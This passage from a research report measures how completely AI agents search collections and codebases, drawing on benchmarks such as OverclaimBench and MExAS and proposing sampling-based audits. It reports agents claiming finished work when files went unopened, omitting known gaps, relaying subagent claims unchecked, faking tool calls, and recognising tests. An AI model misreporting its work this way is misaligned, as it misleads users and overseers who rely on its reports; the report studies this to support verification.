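| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
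| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an unopened file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports in those runs | 276 (81%) | 183 (94%) |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough and reduced misleading reports from 46% of all runs to about 31%. But when a gap remained, the agent was even less likely to disclose it. The drop in disclosure came from the Claude models, since the GPT models almost never disclosed a gap with or without delegation.

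Unfinished reviews with subagents also left a smaller share of files unopened, about 8% on average compared with about 23% without subagents, which may have made the gap harder for the main agent to notice. The main agent may also have relied too much on its subagents' claims. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

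### Searching for every relevant document

OverclaimBench measures whether an agent opened its files, which is different from recall. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) measured recall directly, on a task much closer to legal discovery. Agents searched ten collections, each containing between about 4,700 and 291,000 documents, for every document of a particular kind. About 5% of each collection was relevant. Three of the collections are legal, including one where the agent has to find every contract clause of a given type.

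The researchers tested two OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code. Each agent did 100 runs, searching ten random halves of each of the ten collections. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, read every document in one half of each collection. The costs below are for one search of all ten collections. The last column compares the amount of new text the agent read or wrote with the size of the collections.

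| Agent | Recall | Precision | Cost | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | $36 | 0.06 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | $173 | 0.08 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | $317 | 2.56 times |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | $29 | 1.61 times |

The cheap model read everything, so it achieved almost the same recall as Opus 5.5, at less than a tenth of the cost. Its precision was lower, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could check its results for much less than using Opus 5.5 throughout would cost.

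Inability explains only a small part of the documents the agents missed. When the researchers gave each agent just 100 documents per task, half of them relevant, all three found about 93% of the relevant ones. Recall in the full search was 11 to 30 percentage points lower. Precision also fell, but that comparison is less fair because a collection with few relevant documents gives an agent many more chances to mark an irrelevant one as relevant.

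The agents missed most of these documents because of how they searched. The OpenAI agents usually read a small sample, wrote rules to pick out similar documents, and ran the rules over the whole collection. In one task, the agent had to find statements that contradicted an accompanying passage. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote rules based on clues such as negations, numbers and dates. It read only about 1% of the 290,956 documents and found 18% of the contradictory statements. Opus 5.5 divided the same collection into 179 batches for subagents to read, and found about 80%.

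Searching by rule sometimes works well. In a task about clinical trials, GPT-6 Astra saw most of the text of only about 15% of the documents but found 86% of the relevant ones. Rules work less well when the relevant documents have no common wording. In a collection of computer programs, GPT-6.1 Sol had to find those that an online judge had rejected. It ran the programs on the sample inputs, but 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed those tests, and it missed 197 of the 221. It had found all the rejected programs in the 100-document test, where it could look at every program.

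Recall could be low even when agents read most of the documents. In a collection of court decisions, the agent had to find passages that misstated what an earlier case had decided. Opus 5.5's subagents saw most of the text of 81% of the documents, but its recall was only 34%. The subagents used a weaker model, Haiku 5.5, because of the researchers' budget, so the low recall may be due more to limited ability than to lack of effort.

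### Larger collections and silent reports

The OpenAI agents missed a larger share of the relevant documents as the collections grew. When Zhang and colleagues increased each collection from 10% of its full size to 100%, average recall fell from 80% to 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 84% to 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Recall for Opus 5.5 fell only from 84% to 81%.

The OpenAI agents did not read more when given larger collections. In the contradiction task, GPT-6.1 Sol saw most of the text of 4,510 documents when it had a quarter of the collection, but only 1,338 when it had all of it. The agent seems to have stopped early, since nothing in the task prevented it from reading further. It could also have been limiting its spending deliberately, because reading everything costs more and the prompt did not set a budget.

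Whatever the reason, the user would rarely have learned of it. The researchers read the final message from each of the 300 main runs:

| Agent | Admitted that the search might be incomplete | Mentioned only a limitation of the method | Mentioned neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

Opus 5.5 was much more open about unfinished work than Opus 5 was in OverclaimBench. This does not prove that the newer model is more honest, because Zhang and colleagues counted any warning that the results might be incomplete as an admission, while Smyth and colleagues compared each report with the files the agent had opened. The OpenAI agents' silence is also hard to attribute to the models alone, because those agents ran in different software from Opus 5.5.

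MExAS also takes its answer key from existing datasets, which contain mistakes. GPT-6.2 Sol rechecked 1,000 documents that the agents had apparently returned in error and classified 58.5% of them as relevant. The agents' precision was therefore higher than measured, and the recall figures are less exact than their decimal places suggest.

### Reports on real programming work

Both benchmarks used tasks that researchers had designed. Yang and colleagues, whose study included the failed database repair described earlier, also examined reports from real work. They randomly sampled 500 sessions in which developers had worked with coding agents, selected one report from each session where they could, and removed unsuitable reports, which left 435. One researcher compared every report with the record of the agent's work, and another checked the result.

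At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports, or 37%. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. A claim was unfaithful if the record contradicted it or it went beyond what the record supported.

This figure does not measure how often agents leave work undone without saying so. It includes wrong numbers and unsupported explanations of technical problems, which may be unrelated to unfinished work. It also leaves out cases where an agent skipped part of a task and did not mention it, because the agent made no claim to check.

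A separate collection contains 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In about 69% of these, the agent overstated what it had achieved, and in 32% of the total, it claimed that the work was complete or correct when a required part was not. In one case, a user wanted a web page to offer a dropdown list of domains. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the code would build and reported "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

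Users had noticed all of these problems, so less visible ones may follow a different pattern. Dealing with a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

Yang and colleagues warn that 37% is not an estimate for all coding agents. The developers were early adopters who worked on public code and had agreed to share their logs. The researchers also left some claims unresolved because the record was incomplete, which may have made the figure too low.

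Software can find many of these claims by comparing the report with the record. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra instructions based on the types of error they had found. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of them. Yang and colleagues warn against training agents only to avoid false claims, because an agent can do that by saying less.

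### Knowing when a list is complete

An agent that searches the web has no fixed collection of documents to search, so it has to decide when to stop. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 questions, most of which need several steps of research. For one question, the agent had to list every country with between one and two million people that also meets certain health criteria. The two best agents, Gemini Deep Research and GPT-5 Pro, answered about two-thirds of the questions exactly right.

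About 10% of Gemini's answers were entirely wrong, 14% contained only some of the correct items, and 10% contained all of them plus at least one wrong one. The last group matters because an agent can raise its recall by adding doubtful items, so a user who asks only for completeness may get a longer list instead of a better search.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gupta and colleagues also scored only the final answers, so they generally cannot tell whether an agent stopped early, could not find a source or misread it. They do describe one clear case of inability, in which GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data it needed, said it could not open the file, and stopped. The user therefore knew why the answer was incomplete. Gemini looked for other sources and got part of the answer.

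### What the developers test

AI companies also test for misreporting and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems found in coding work.

OpenAI had already tried to correct this behaviour. It concluded that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions because its training had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 94% of their reports on unfinished reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. One possible explanation is that learning to admit that a task could not be done may not teach a model to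 admit that it left part of a task undone. Neither OpenAI's results nor OverclaimBench tests that idea.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". A blocker is an obstacle that prevents an agent from doing its work, such as a missing file. The November 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they failed to mention a blocker more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

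Those tests cover cases where an agent could not do the work and did not say so, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could have opened every file. A good result on one would not guarantee a good result on the other. The effect of the extra instructions is encouraging because it suggests developers can improve disclosure without making the model better at the work.

Broader measures of misalignment are less informative about unfinished work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious signs of misalignment with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. That total could fall even if agents more often failed to report unfinished work. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

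There is less evidence about early stopping in the newest models. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained of tasks ending too early, but the complaints did not include measurements. OpenAI believed that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements.

### Compared with the recall that courts accept

In MExAS, GPT-6 Astra averaged 70% recall and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 82%, close to the 70% to 80% that courts often treat as adequate. Both averages are higher than the commercial tool's recall in the Irish tests, which was estimated from blind samples at 24% to 69%. But these figures do not show that an agent would pass validation in a lawsuit.

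One reason is that lawyers disagree about relevance so often that even a careful reviewer may score only about 70%. The MExAS agents agreed with the answer key much more closely, finding 93% of the relevant documents when they had only 100 documents to read. Relative to that figure, GPT-6 Astra missed about a quarter of the documents it could have recognised, whereas a legal review with the same recall might have missed very few.

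Recall also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra found 96% of the medical notes that contained errors and 91% of the contract clauses, but only 34% of the misstated court decisions and 26% of the contradictions. A court asks about the recall of one search in one case, so an average over ten other collections would be of little use. Many legal collections are also larger than any in MExAS, and the OpenAI agents' recall fell as collections grew.

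The bigger difference may be what the recipient learns. Under an order like the one in *Andersen*, a requesting party can ask what share of the relevant documents the whole process found. In 184 of the 200 main runs with OpenAI's models, the user received a list of results and no sign that anything might be missing. A search that found 26% of the relevant documents could look as complete as one that found 96%.

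Lawyers are not necessarily better than AI agents at judging their own work. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment greatly overestimated their recall, and the plaintiffs in *Schulte* could not obtain LinkedIn's error estimates. Where legal practice does better, it is because an agreement or a judge requires someone to sample the documents the search left out.

An agent's own admission is a poor substitute for that sample. A user warned that results "may be incomplete" can't tell whether two documents are missing or 2,000. One of the OpenAI agents was more specific, reporting that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". The user could calculate from this that the agent had read about 4% of the collection, but not how many relevant documents were in the other 96%.

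## Applying the sampling protocol to an agent's search of a known collection

The agent task most like a legal document search is finding every item of some kind in a fixed collection. The user can list all the items, so they can draw a random sample from the ones the agent left out. The protocol described here adapts the *Broiler Chicken* method to agents and adds the conditions that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari set for a valid certificate. It is not an existing standard, and nobody appears to have tested it on agents' work.

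Relativity's language-model review tool already does part of this by reporting elusion, precision, recall and richness with 95% confidence intervals. But that tool sorts documents into relevant and not relevant, while an agent can also leave items unopened. *Agentic Document Review* (2025), a white paper from Syllo, which sells reviews by agents, reports estimated recall of 93.4% to 100% for the company's last ten reviews. O'Halloran and colleagues advised lawyers to be wary of figures that close to 100%.

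### The eight steps

Suppose a company has 50,000 contracts and wants an agent to find every one that contains an exclusivity commitment.

1. **List the items.** The user gives each contract an identifier and records the total. Contracts that the software cannot read, such as poor scans, stay on the list.
2. **Define relevance in writing.** The definition should settle foreseeable doubts before the search starts. The one that Zhang and colleagues gave their agents for exclusivity clauses covers a promise to buy all of some product from one supplier, and also a ban on selling to third parties.
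3. **Freeze the answer.** When the agent reports that it has finished, the user saves its list and allows no more changes.
4. **Split the collection.** The saved list and the record of the agent's actions divide the contracts into those it reported, those it opened and rejected, and those it never opened.
5. **Draw a random sample from each group.**
6. **Label the samples blind.** A lawyer labels all the sampled contracts in mixed order, without seeing the agent's decisions or reasons.
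7. **Estimate recall,** scaling up each sample to the size of its group, as in the legal protocol.
8. **Accept the answer, extend the search or redo it,** under a rule that the user wrote down before drawing the samples.

The user should keep the samples and labels somewhere the agent cannot reach. A lawyer's software has no reason to look for the validation sample, but an agent that searches a whole folder may find it.

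Step 4 needs a rule for what counts as opened. Zhang and colleagues looked for five-word sequences that appear in only one document, and checked which of them the agent's tools had returned. They ignored the agent's own messages and commands, because the model had written those itself. The agent had never seen a document's text if none of its sequences appeared, and had seen most of the text if at least half did. It is safer to put contracts that fall in between in a fourth group, or to count them as never opened.

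An agent can also report a contract it never opened. When GPT-6.1 Sol searched for contradictions, its rules picked out 1,523 of its 2,057 correct answers without the model seeing any of their text. Such items belong in the reported group.

Mistakes in sorting the remaining contracts do not bias the recall estimate, as long as each contract is in exactly one group and the user finishes sorting before drawing the samples. These mistakes only make it harder to tell why the agent missed something.

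### The contract search

In this example, the agent reports 2,400 contracts, rejects 17,600 and never opens 30,000. The lawyer labels 1,600 contracts:

| Group | Contracts | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,400 | 200 | 190 | 2,280 |
| Opened and rejected | 17,600 | 400 | 4 | 176 |
| Never opened | 30,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 450 |
| Total | 50,000 | 1,600 | 209 | 2,906 |

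Estimated recall is 2,280 out of 2,906, or 78%. The standard errors of the three counts are about 37, 88 and 115 contracts, which gives a 95% interval for recall from about 71% to 86%. Webber's simulation method, which works better with small counts, gives about 70% to 85%. If the user divides the 5% chance of error equally among the three groups, the guaranteed minimum recall is only about 64%.

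At 20 to 25 documents an hour, the labelling takes 64 to 80 hours, though long contracts could take longer. Narrowing the margin from 7.7 to five percentage points would take roughly 3,800 labels. Guaranteeing a recall of 70% would take roughly 4,000 labels, or 160 to 200 hours. Both estimates assume that the larger samples would contain relevant contracts at the same rates.

As in the legal examples, splitting the collection adds little precision (a single random sample of 1,600 would have a margin of about 8.4 points), but it shows where the missed contracts are.

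### Accept, extend or redo

About 72% of the estimated misses are contracts that the agent never opened. If it opened everything it reported, its coverage was 40%, and it recognised about 93% of the relevant contracts that it opened. The rejected sample contained only four relevant contracts, so the 93% figure could be as low as roughly 85% or as high as 97%. The agent seems to have read well but stopped too early, so the best remedy is to extend the search. If it did equally well on the other 30,000 contracts, overall recall would rise to about 93%.

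If most of the misses had been among the rejected contracts, opening more contracts would not have solved the problem. The user would have needed to clarify the definition or use a stronger model, then redo the search.

Extending the search may cost much less than the audit. Zhang and colleagues used a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, to read all 4,081 clinical-trial records for $3.34. The records averaged about 6,400 tokens (word fragments). At the same rate, reading 30,000 contracts of that length would cost about $25. Luna's precision was low, so a stronger model would have to check what it found, but the total would probably still be small compared with the cost of 64 hours of a lawyer's time.

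This weakens the case for using the courts' usual range of 70% to 80%. Judges accept that range partly because further review by people is expensive. A user who can have the remaining contracts read for $25 has little reason to accept 78%. Before paying anyone to label a sample, the user should usually insist that an agent open everything. The user would then need a fresh sample, because the first one was used to test the old answer.

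Before extending or redoing anything, the user should also check the labels. A labeller who wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant contracts as relevant would produce about four false alarms in the rejected sample and ten in the never-opened one. The lawyer marked four contracts as relevant in the first sample and 15 in the second. If 14 of those 19 apparent misses were false alarms, recall would be about 94%. A second lawyer can check all 19 in an hour, preferably with other contracts mixed in to hide which ones are in doubt. A language model could replace the lawyers only if people had first measured its error rates.

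The 19 contracts may also matter more than the percentage. If one of them prevents the company from selling its main product in a large market, the user should extend the search regardless of the recall.

### Coverage against recall

Software can compute coverage from the action record without labels, which makes it a tempting substitute for recall. The table compares the two for four of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. Coverage here is the share of documents for which the agent or its subagents saw at least half of the distinctive text.

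| Task | GPT-6.1 Sol: coverage | GPT-6.1 Sol: recall | Claude Opus 5.5: coverage | Claude Opus 5.5: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses of a given type | 53% | 91% | 79% | 91% |
| Trials in which an outcome decreased | 11% | 78% | 44% | 97% |
| Claims that the evidence refutes | 11% | 55% | 97% | 86% |
| Misstated court decisions | 3% | 24% | 81% | 34% |

Opus covered far more of the contract clauses than Sol but found no more of the relevant clauses. It covered about the same share of the court decisions as of the contract clauses, but its recall on the court decisions was only 34%. A user who saw only the coverage figures could not have known that Opus's recall differed between the two collections.

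When an agent opens a file, we know only that some of the file's text reached the model. In the clinical-trial task, Opus's subagents mostly saw short excerpts that a program had chosen by matching keywords. In Smyth and colleagues' main experiment, agents saw every distinctive line in only 19% of runs, and even agents that had opened every file missed about a third of the planted defects.

Low coverage is still a useful warning. In three of the tasks, including the court decisions, OpenAI's agents had never seen any text from 84% to 98% of the relevant documents they missed. A user can compute coverage first, send the agent back if it is low, and wait to label documents until the search has at least reached every item.

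### What agents make easier

An agent's record contains everything its tools returned, so the user can check what it saw, whereas nobody can check which paragraphs a tired lawyer skipped. If the agent searched by rule, the user can often read the rules too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to use a random sample of relevant items to measure what each rule in a sequence adds to the ones before it. The later rules are hard to assess because few relevant items remain for them to find.

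Separate software should keep the record, because the record is reliable only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. If an agent falsely claimed to have read documents, the user would misjudge why it had missed some, but the recall estimate would remain valid because it depends on the frozen list and the lawyer's labels.

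Agents can also repeat a search cheaply. One run over about 4,150 contract clauses cost $2 to $9, depending on the agent, and took less than 20 minutes. A user could run the search three times, merge the lists and freeze the merged list before sampling. It would miss no more relevant contracts than any single run, although it would probably contain more irrelevant ones.

A rerun cannot replace the sample, however. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a research review in which four screening methods had all dropped the same 209 records. A later run with a different model kept 13 of them. On reassessment, 11 were clearly irrelevant and two deserved a closer look. The rerun showed that the dropped records could include relevant ones, but not how many, because nobody had checked the other 196.

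### What agents make harder

The same agent may search differently each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents answering research questions took between 2 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions in ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure. Across the ten random halves of each collection in MExAS, Opus's recall on the contradiction task ranged from 31% to 84%. GPT-6.1 Sol's recall ranged from 23% to 77% on rejected computer programs, but only from 88% to 93% on contract clauses. Differences between the documents in each half explain some of the variation, but they don't easily explain the widest ranges.

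The estimate of 78% therefore applies to the saved list of 2,400 contracts, not to the agent's instructions or settings. If the user repeats the search, the estimate does not apply to the new list.

The user can, however, test several lists with one set of labels, if all the lists are final before testing and the user adjusts for the greater chance that one passes by luck. In one of Opus's contradiction searches, its subagents marked 5,161 documents as "uncertain", and Opus looked at 30 of them before including them all in its answer. Recall was 80%, but precision was only 55%. With a single labelled sample, the user could have compared the list with and without the uncertain documents.

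Subagents also complicate the record. Across its 100 runs, Opus itself saw most of the text of only 1% of the documents, while its subagents did so for 79%. Opus saw no text from 78% of the correct answers it returned. A user who checked only the main agent's record would conclude that Opus had opened almost nothing. Smyth and colleagues solved this by collecting every subagent's record and counting a file as opened if any agent had seen a distinctive line from it.

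The user should save the main agent's instructions to its subagents, because these can change the task. In one search for medical errors, Opus told its subagents to expect errors in about half of the notes, when only 3.8% contained any. Recall reached 97%, but about half of the notes Opus returned had no error according to the answer key. The user should also save the subagents' ratings. In a search for drug reactions, Opus filtered the articles by keyword, had subagents rate excerpts from those that passed, and chose its own cut-off. Of the 232 correct answers it missed, 196 had passed the filter but were rated below the cut-off. An audit would find these misses among the opened and rejected items, but the user would need the saved ratings to tell whether a lower cut-off could have recovered them.

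### When to check everything

Sampling saves little work on a small task. Suppose an agent has 40 contracts to check and misses one. If the user samples 20 of the 40, there is a 50% chance that the sample won't include the missed contract. To show with 95% confidence that nothing is missing, the user would have to label about 95% of the excluded contracts, so they might as well read all 40, which takes about two hours.

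The table shows how the number of labels changes with the size of the collection. In each case, the agent has correctly reported 4% of the items, and the user wants to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. The figures assume the best case, in which the sample of excluded items contains nothing relevant.

| Items in collection | Misses allowed | Excluded items | Labels needed | Share of excluded items |
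|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 96 | 75 | 78% |
| 500 | 5 | 480 | 189 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 4,800 | 274 | 6% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 48,000 | 287 | 0.6% |

The user needs almost as many labels for 5,000 items as for 50,000. With a few hundred items or fewer, sampling saves so little reading that checking every item is usually better, especially if one miss could be serious.

Many agent tasks are this small, including those in OverclaimBench, whose largest collection has 519 files. If an agent overlooked one defective file in that collection, a random sample of 100 would have only a 19% chance of including it. Some of the benchmark's defects are also visible only when a reader compares several files. Sampling one file at a time would not reveal these in a collection of any size, because the protocol relies on a labeller being able to judge each file separately.

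### One job or many jobs

The contract audit's sample represents the 50,000 contracts in that collection, and its result doesn't apply to the same agent's next search. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give certificates for a larger population, which could cover future contracts if they came from the same source as the sample. Such a certificate would suit a fixed set of rules that a company runs on new contracts every month, but not an agent that writes new rules each time.

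To certify an agent over many jobs, the user has to sample jobs. If all 59 jobs in a random sample reach the required recall, the user can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such jobs would. But each job needs its own audit to measure recall. At 1,600 labels per audit, the sample would take 94,400 labels, and some estimates would still be far enough off that the user would pass a bad search or fail a good one. Benchmarks with known answers don't need these audits, but they measure performance on their own tasks, which may be easier or harder than the user's.

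An agent's average can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran the same set of database tasks three times with each of three older models. The overall pass rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, but 21 or 22 tasks switched between passing and failing with two of the models, and seven did with the third. The average may be enough for choosing an agent to run thousands of jobs, but someone relying on a single contract search needs to know how that search went.

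The number of jobs needed also depends on the decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed published results to find how much of a benchmark must be run to show reliably which of two agents scores higher. It took 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, and 90% for SWE-bench Verified, which tests them on software repairs. For SWE-bench Lite, a related set of repairs, even 95% was not enough under the strictest comparison. Requiring one agent to be ahead by at least five percentage points lowered the number of Lite tasks needed.

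Huang also required each partial run to include tasks from every group, such as every software project, since an agent can do well on one and badly on the rest. A company certifying an agent for document searches would also need to sample different kinds of search. The results in MExAS suggest that a hundred successful searches for contract clauses would be weak evidence of how well the agent finds misstated court decisions.

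## Checking completeness when there is no list of items

The contract audit works only because the company can list all 50,000 contracts before the search starts. Many jobs that people give to agents have no such list. If a company asks an agent to find the bugs in a program, nobody can list the bugs first, because finding them is the job. The same is true of the papers relevant to a research question and the needs implied by a short request.

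### Why random sampling no longer works

A random sample needs a set to draw from, such as the excluded documents in a legal review. After a bug search, the user has only the bugs the agent reported and cannot randomly sample the rest. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that labels on returned items alone cannot set a limit on how many are missing, so an agent that reports 30 real bugs may have missed five or 500.

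The user could sample places where bugs might be instead of sampling bugs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small units that code is divided into, and an expert examines a random 300 of those in which the agent found nothing. The user could then estimate how many more bugs this expert would find by examining every function, but not how many exist. A lawyer can usually tell whether a contract contains an exclusivity clause by reading it, but an expert who finds no bug in a function may have overlooked one. The expert could also miss bugs that arise only when several functions interact.

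Even repeated expert searches can miss a lot. GlobaLeaks, a platform for whistleblowers, had been through six independent professional audits in 13 years. *What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a review using a language model then found 29 confirmed vulnerabilities, for about $3,140 in model fees. Some may have been introduced after the earlier audits. Prossimo, a project that promotes safer programming languages, expects AI to remove many of Firefox's security bugs in 2026 but says that nobody knows how many there are.

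Agents that search the web have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent has to distinguish something it hasn't found yet from something that doesn't exist.

### Turning the request into a written list

One substitute is to list everything the request requires and check each requirement. Software teams already do this with acceptance criteria, the conditions a finished feature must meet. Suppose a shop asks an agent to let customers download their data. The criteria might be that the download includes orders, messages and addresses, that only the account's owner can use it, that it works for very large accounts, and that the help page explains it. Someone then tests each criterion and records the evidence.

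In Yang and colleagues' study, an agent added a dropdown menu to one form and reported that all the changes were in place. A list like this, with a separate line for each place where the field appeared, would have revealed the unchanged controls.

Having the agent write the list takes little effort, but anything it overlooks will be missing from both the work and the list. A user writing the list knows the purpose of the job but may leave out what seems obvious, or not know that a change in one place requires a change in another. It is better to have a second person or model write the list from the request and the materials, without seeing the agent's work, and to have the user approve it. The agent can suggest additions but should not be able to remove items.

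Two people can also draft lists separately and compare them. Gupta and colleagues checked their benchmark's answers in a similar way. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the original answer, and the team investigated any disagreement and removed questions they found ambiguous. Differences between the two lists would likewise show where the request is unclear, while the user can still clarify it.

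Checking an agent's work against a list won't reveal items missing from the list. If a request implies 50 items but the list has only 40, an agent that completes all 40 has finished 100% of the list but only 80% of the job. The same problem arises in e-discovery when reviewers read a document request too narrowly, and a larger sample won't reveal it.

Completeness is easier to check when software can build the list of items. To replace an outdated function throughout a program, an agent needs to know every place that uses it. A text search may not find them all. In November 2026, volunteers began to tidy a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that filled about 175,000 files. One of them deleted eight definitions that seemed unused, but the text search had missed a name because it came after a dot. The deletion broke the project, and six of the definitions were restored three minutes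 later.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami et al., 2026) measures how much such searches miss by comparing them with an index built from the compiled files, in which the software has already worked out what each name refers to. In 1,000 randomly chosen modules, a simple text search found only 16% of the uses of definitions from other files, and a more careful one found 45%. An agent that relied on either search's results to check its work could convert every use they list and still miss most of them.

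A reliable list of this kind also makes the legal method usable again. If the list has 5,000 entries and each takes a person several minutes to check, the user can check a random sample of them.

### Planting known defects

Another substitute is to plant defects in the material and count how many the agent finds. Suppose a company plants 20 bugs in a program, and the agent finds 15 of them along with 30 real bugs. If the agent is equally likely to find a real bug and a planted one, it found about 75% of the real bugs, so there were about 40 and it missed about 10.

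With only 20 planted bugs, this estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the agent's success rate is about 51% to 91%, so the program could have had from 33 to 59 real bugs. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points would take about 288 planted bugs.

The method fails if planted bugs are easier to find than real ones. If the agent in the example found 75% of the planted bugs but only half of the real ones, the program had 60 real bugs and the agent missed 30. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method to a 1972 proposal by Harlan Mills. It also cites a later objection by John Musa and others that planted bugs are much easier to find because programmers' accidental ones are hard to imitate.

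One remedy is to use documents into which researchers have reintroduced real defects, as Briand and colleagues did. The original writers had made these defects, or people had found them later in development. They are more realistic than invented defects, but somebody still found them, so we can learn little from them about defects that everyone overlooks.

Checking that planted defects are fair can make them less representative of real ones. Smyth and colleagues checked that a model could report each planted defect when it reviewed only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. This suited their purpose, but it excludes defects that a model cannot recognise even when given only the relevant files, and a real program may have many of those.

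The number of defects in each file also affects what share of them a model finds. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C programs when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, describes the same pattern in 20,000 files. The models in the first study are old, and current ones may do better. Still, a test with one planted bug per file could overestimate how well an agent handles a file with many.

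The agent must also be unable to recognise the planted bugs. It could identify them from the program's change history or from differences in style. Some newer models also show signs of detecting when someone is testing them. The company must record every planted bug and remove them all afterwards.

For a literature review, instead of planting items, the user can write down 20 relevant papers they already know, hide the list from the agent, and count how many it finds. The result will probably overstate how complete the search was, because papers the user knows are likely to be well known and easy to find.

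### Comparing two searches

The last substitute comes from biology, where it is called capture-recapture. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and let them go. Later they catch more and count how many have marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the fish.

Two bug searches can work the same way. Suppose one finds 40 bugs and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second search found 20 of the first search's 40 bugs, or half. If it also found half of all the bugs, and it found 30, there must be 60:

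estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the searches found 50 different bugs, or 83% of the estimated 60. A standard formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 50 to 70 total bugs, so even if the method's assumptions hold, the searches may have found anywhere from 72% to all of them.

The calculation assumes that finding a bug in one search does not make it more or less likely that the other search finds it. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of all bugs that each search finds, and *c* the share that both find. For large numbers of bugs:

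estimated total ≈ true total × (a × b) ÷ c

If the searches are independent, *c* equals *a* × *b* and the estimate is right. If both tend to find and miss the same bugs, *c* is larger and the estimate is too low.

For example, suppose the program also has 40 subtle bugs that neither search could find. The counts of 40, 30 and 20 would be the same, so the estimate would still be 60. But the program would have 100 bugs, and the searches would have found 50% of them instead of 83%.

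This can happen even if the searchers never communicate, because some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and each search has an 80% chance of finding each easy bug and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each search finds 50 bugs, and 34 of them are found by both. The estimated total is then about 74. Together the searches find 66 different bugs, which is about 90% of the estimated total but only 66% of the actual total.

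Other mistakes raise the estimate. Suppose each search reported five false alarms that the other did not. Without them, the estimate would be 35 × 25 ÷ 20, or about 44, instead of 60. Takamatsu and colleagues show that when one of the two lists is complete and correct, false entries in the other raise the estimate by a predictable amount. Their text searches had a precision of 82% and 87%, and the estimates were 1.22 and 1.14 times the true number. The estimate also rises if two reports describe the same bug so differently that nobody notices the match.

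The estimate is also too high if the searchers specialise. If one looks mainly for weak passwords and the other for unsafe database queries, they will find few of the same problems, however thorough they are.

### What happened with human inspectors

Software engineers have studied capture-recapture since the early 1990s as a way to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Briand and colleagues tested it with professionals at NASA, who inspected requirements documents that each contained 15 to 29 known defects. They combined the inspectors into teams of different sizes and compared several capture-recapture formulas.

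The three steadiest formulas gave median estimates of total defects that were 36% to 52% too low with two inspectors and 28% to 34% too low with three. Other formulas were closer on average but occasionally gave totals several times too high. Briand and colleagues concluded that no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended one that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

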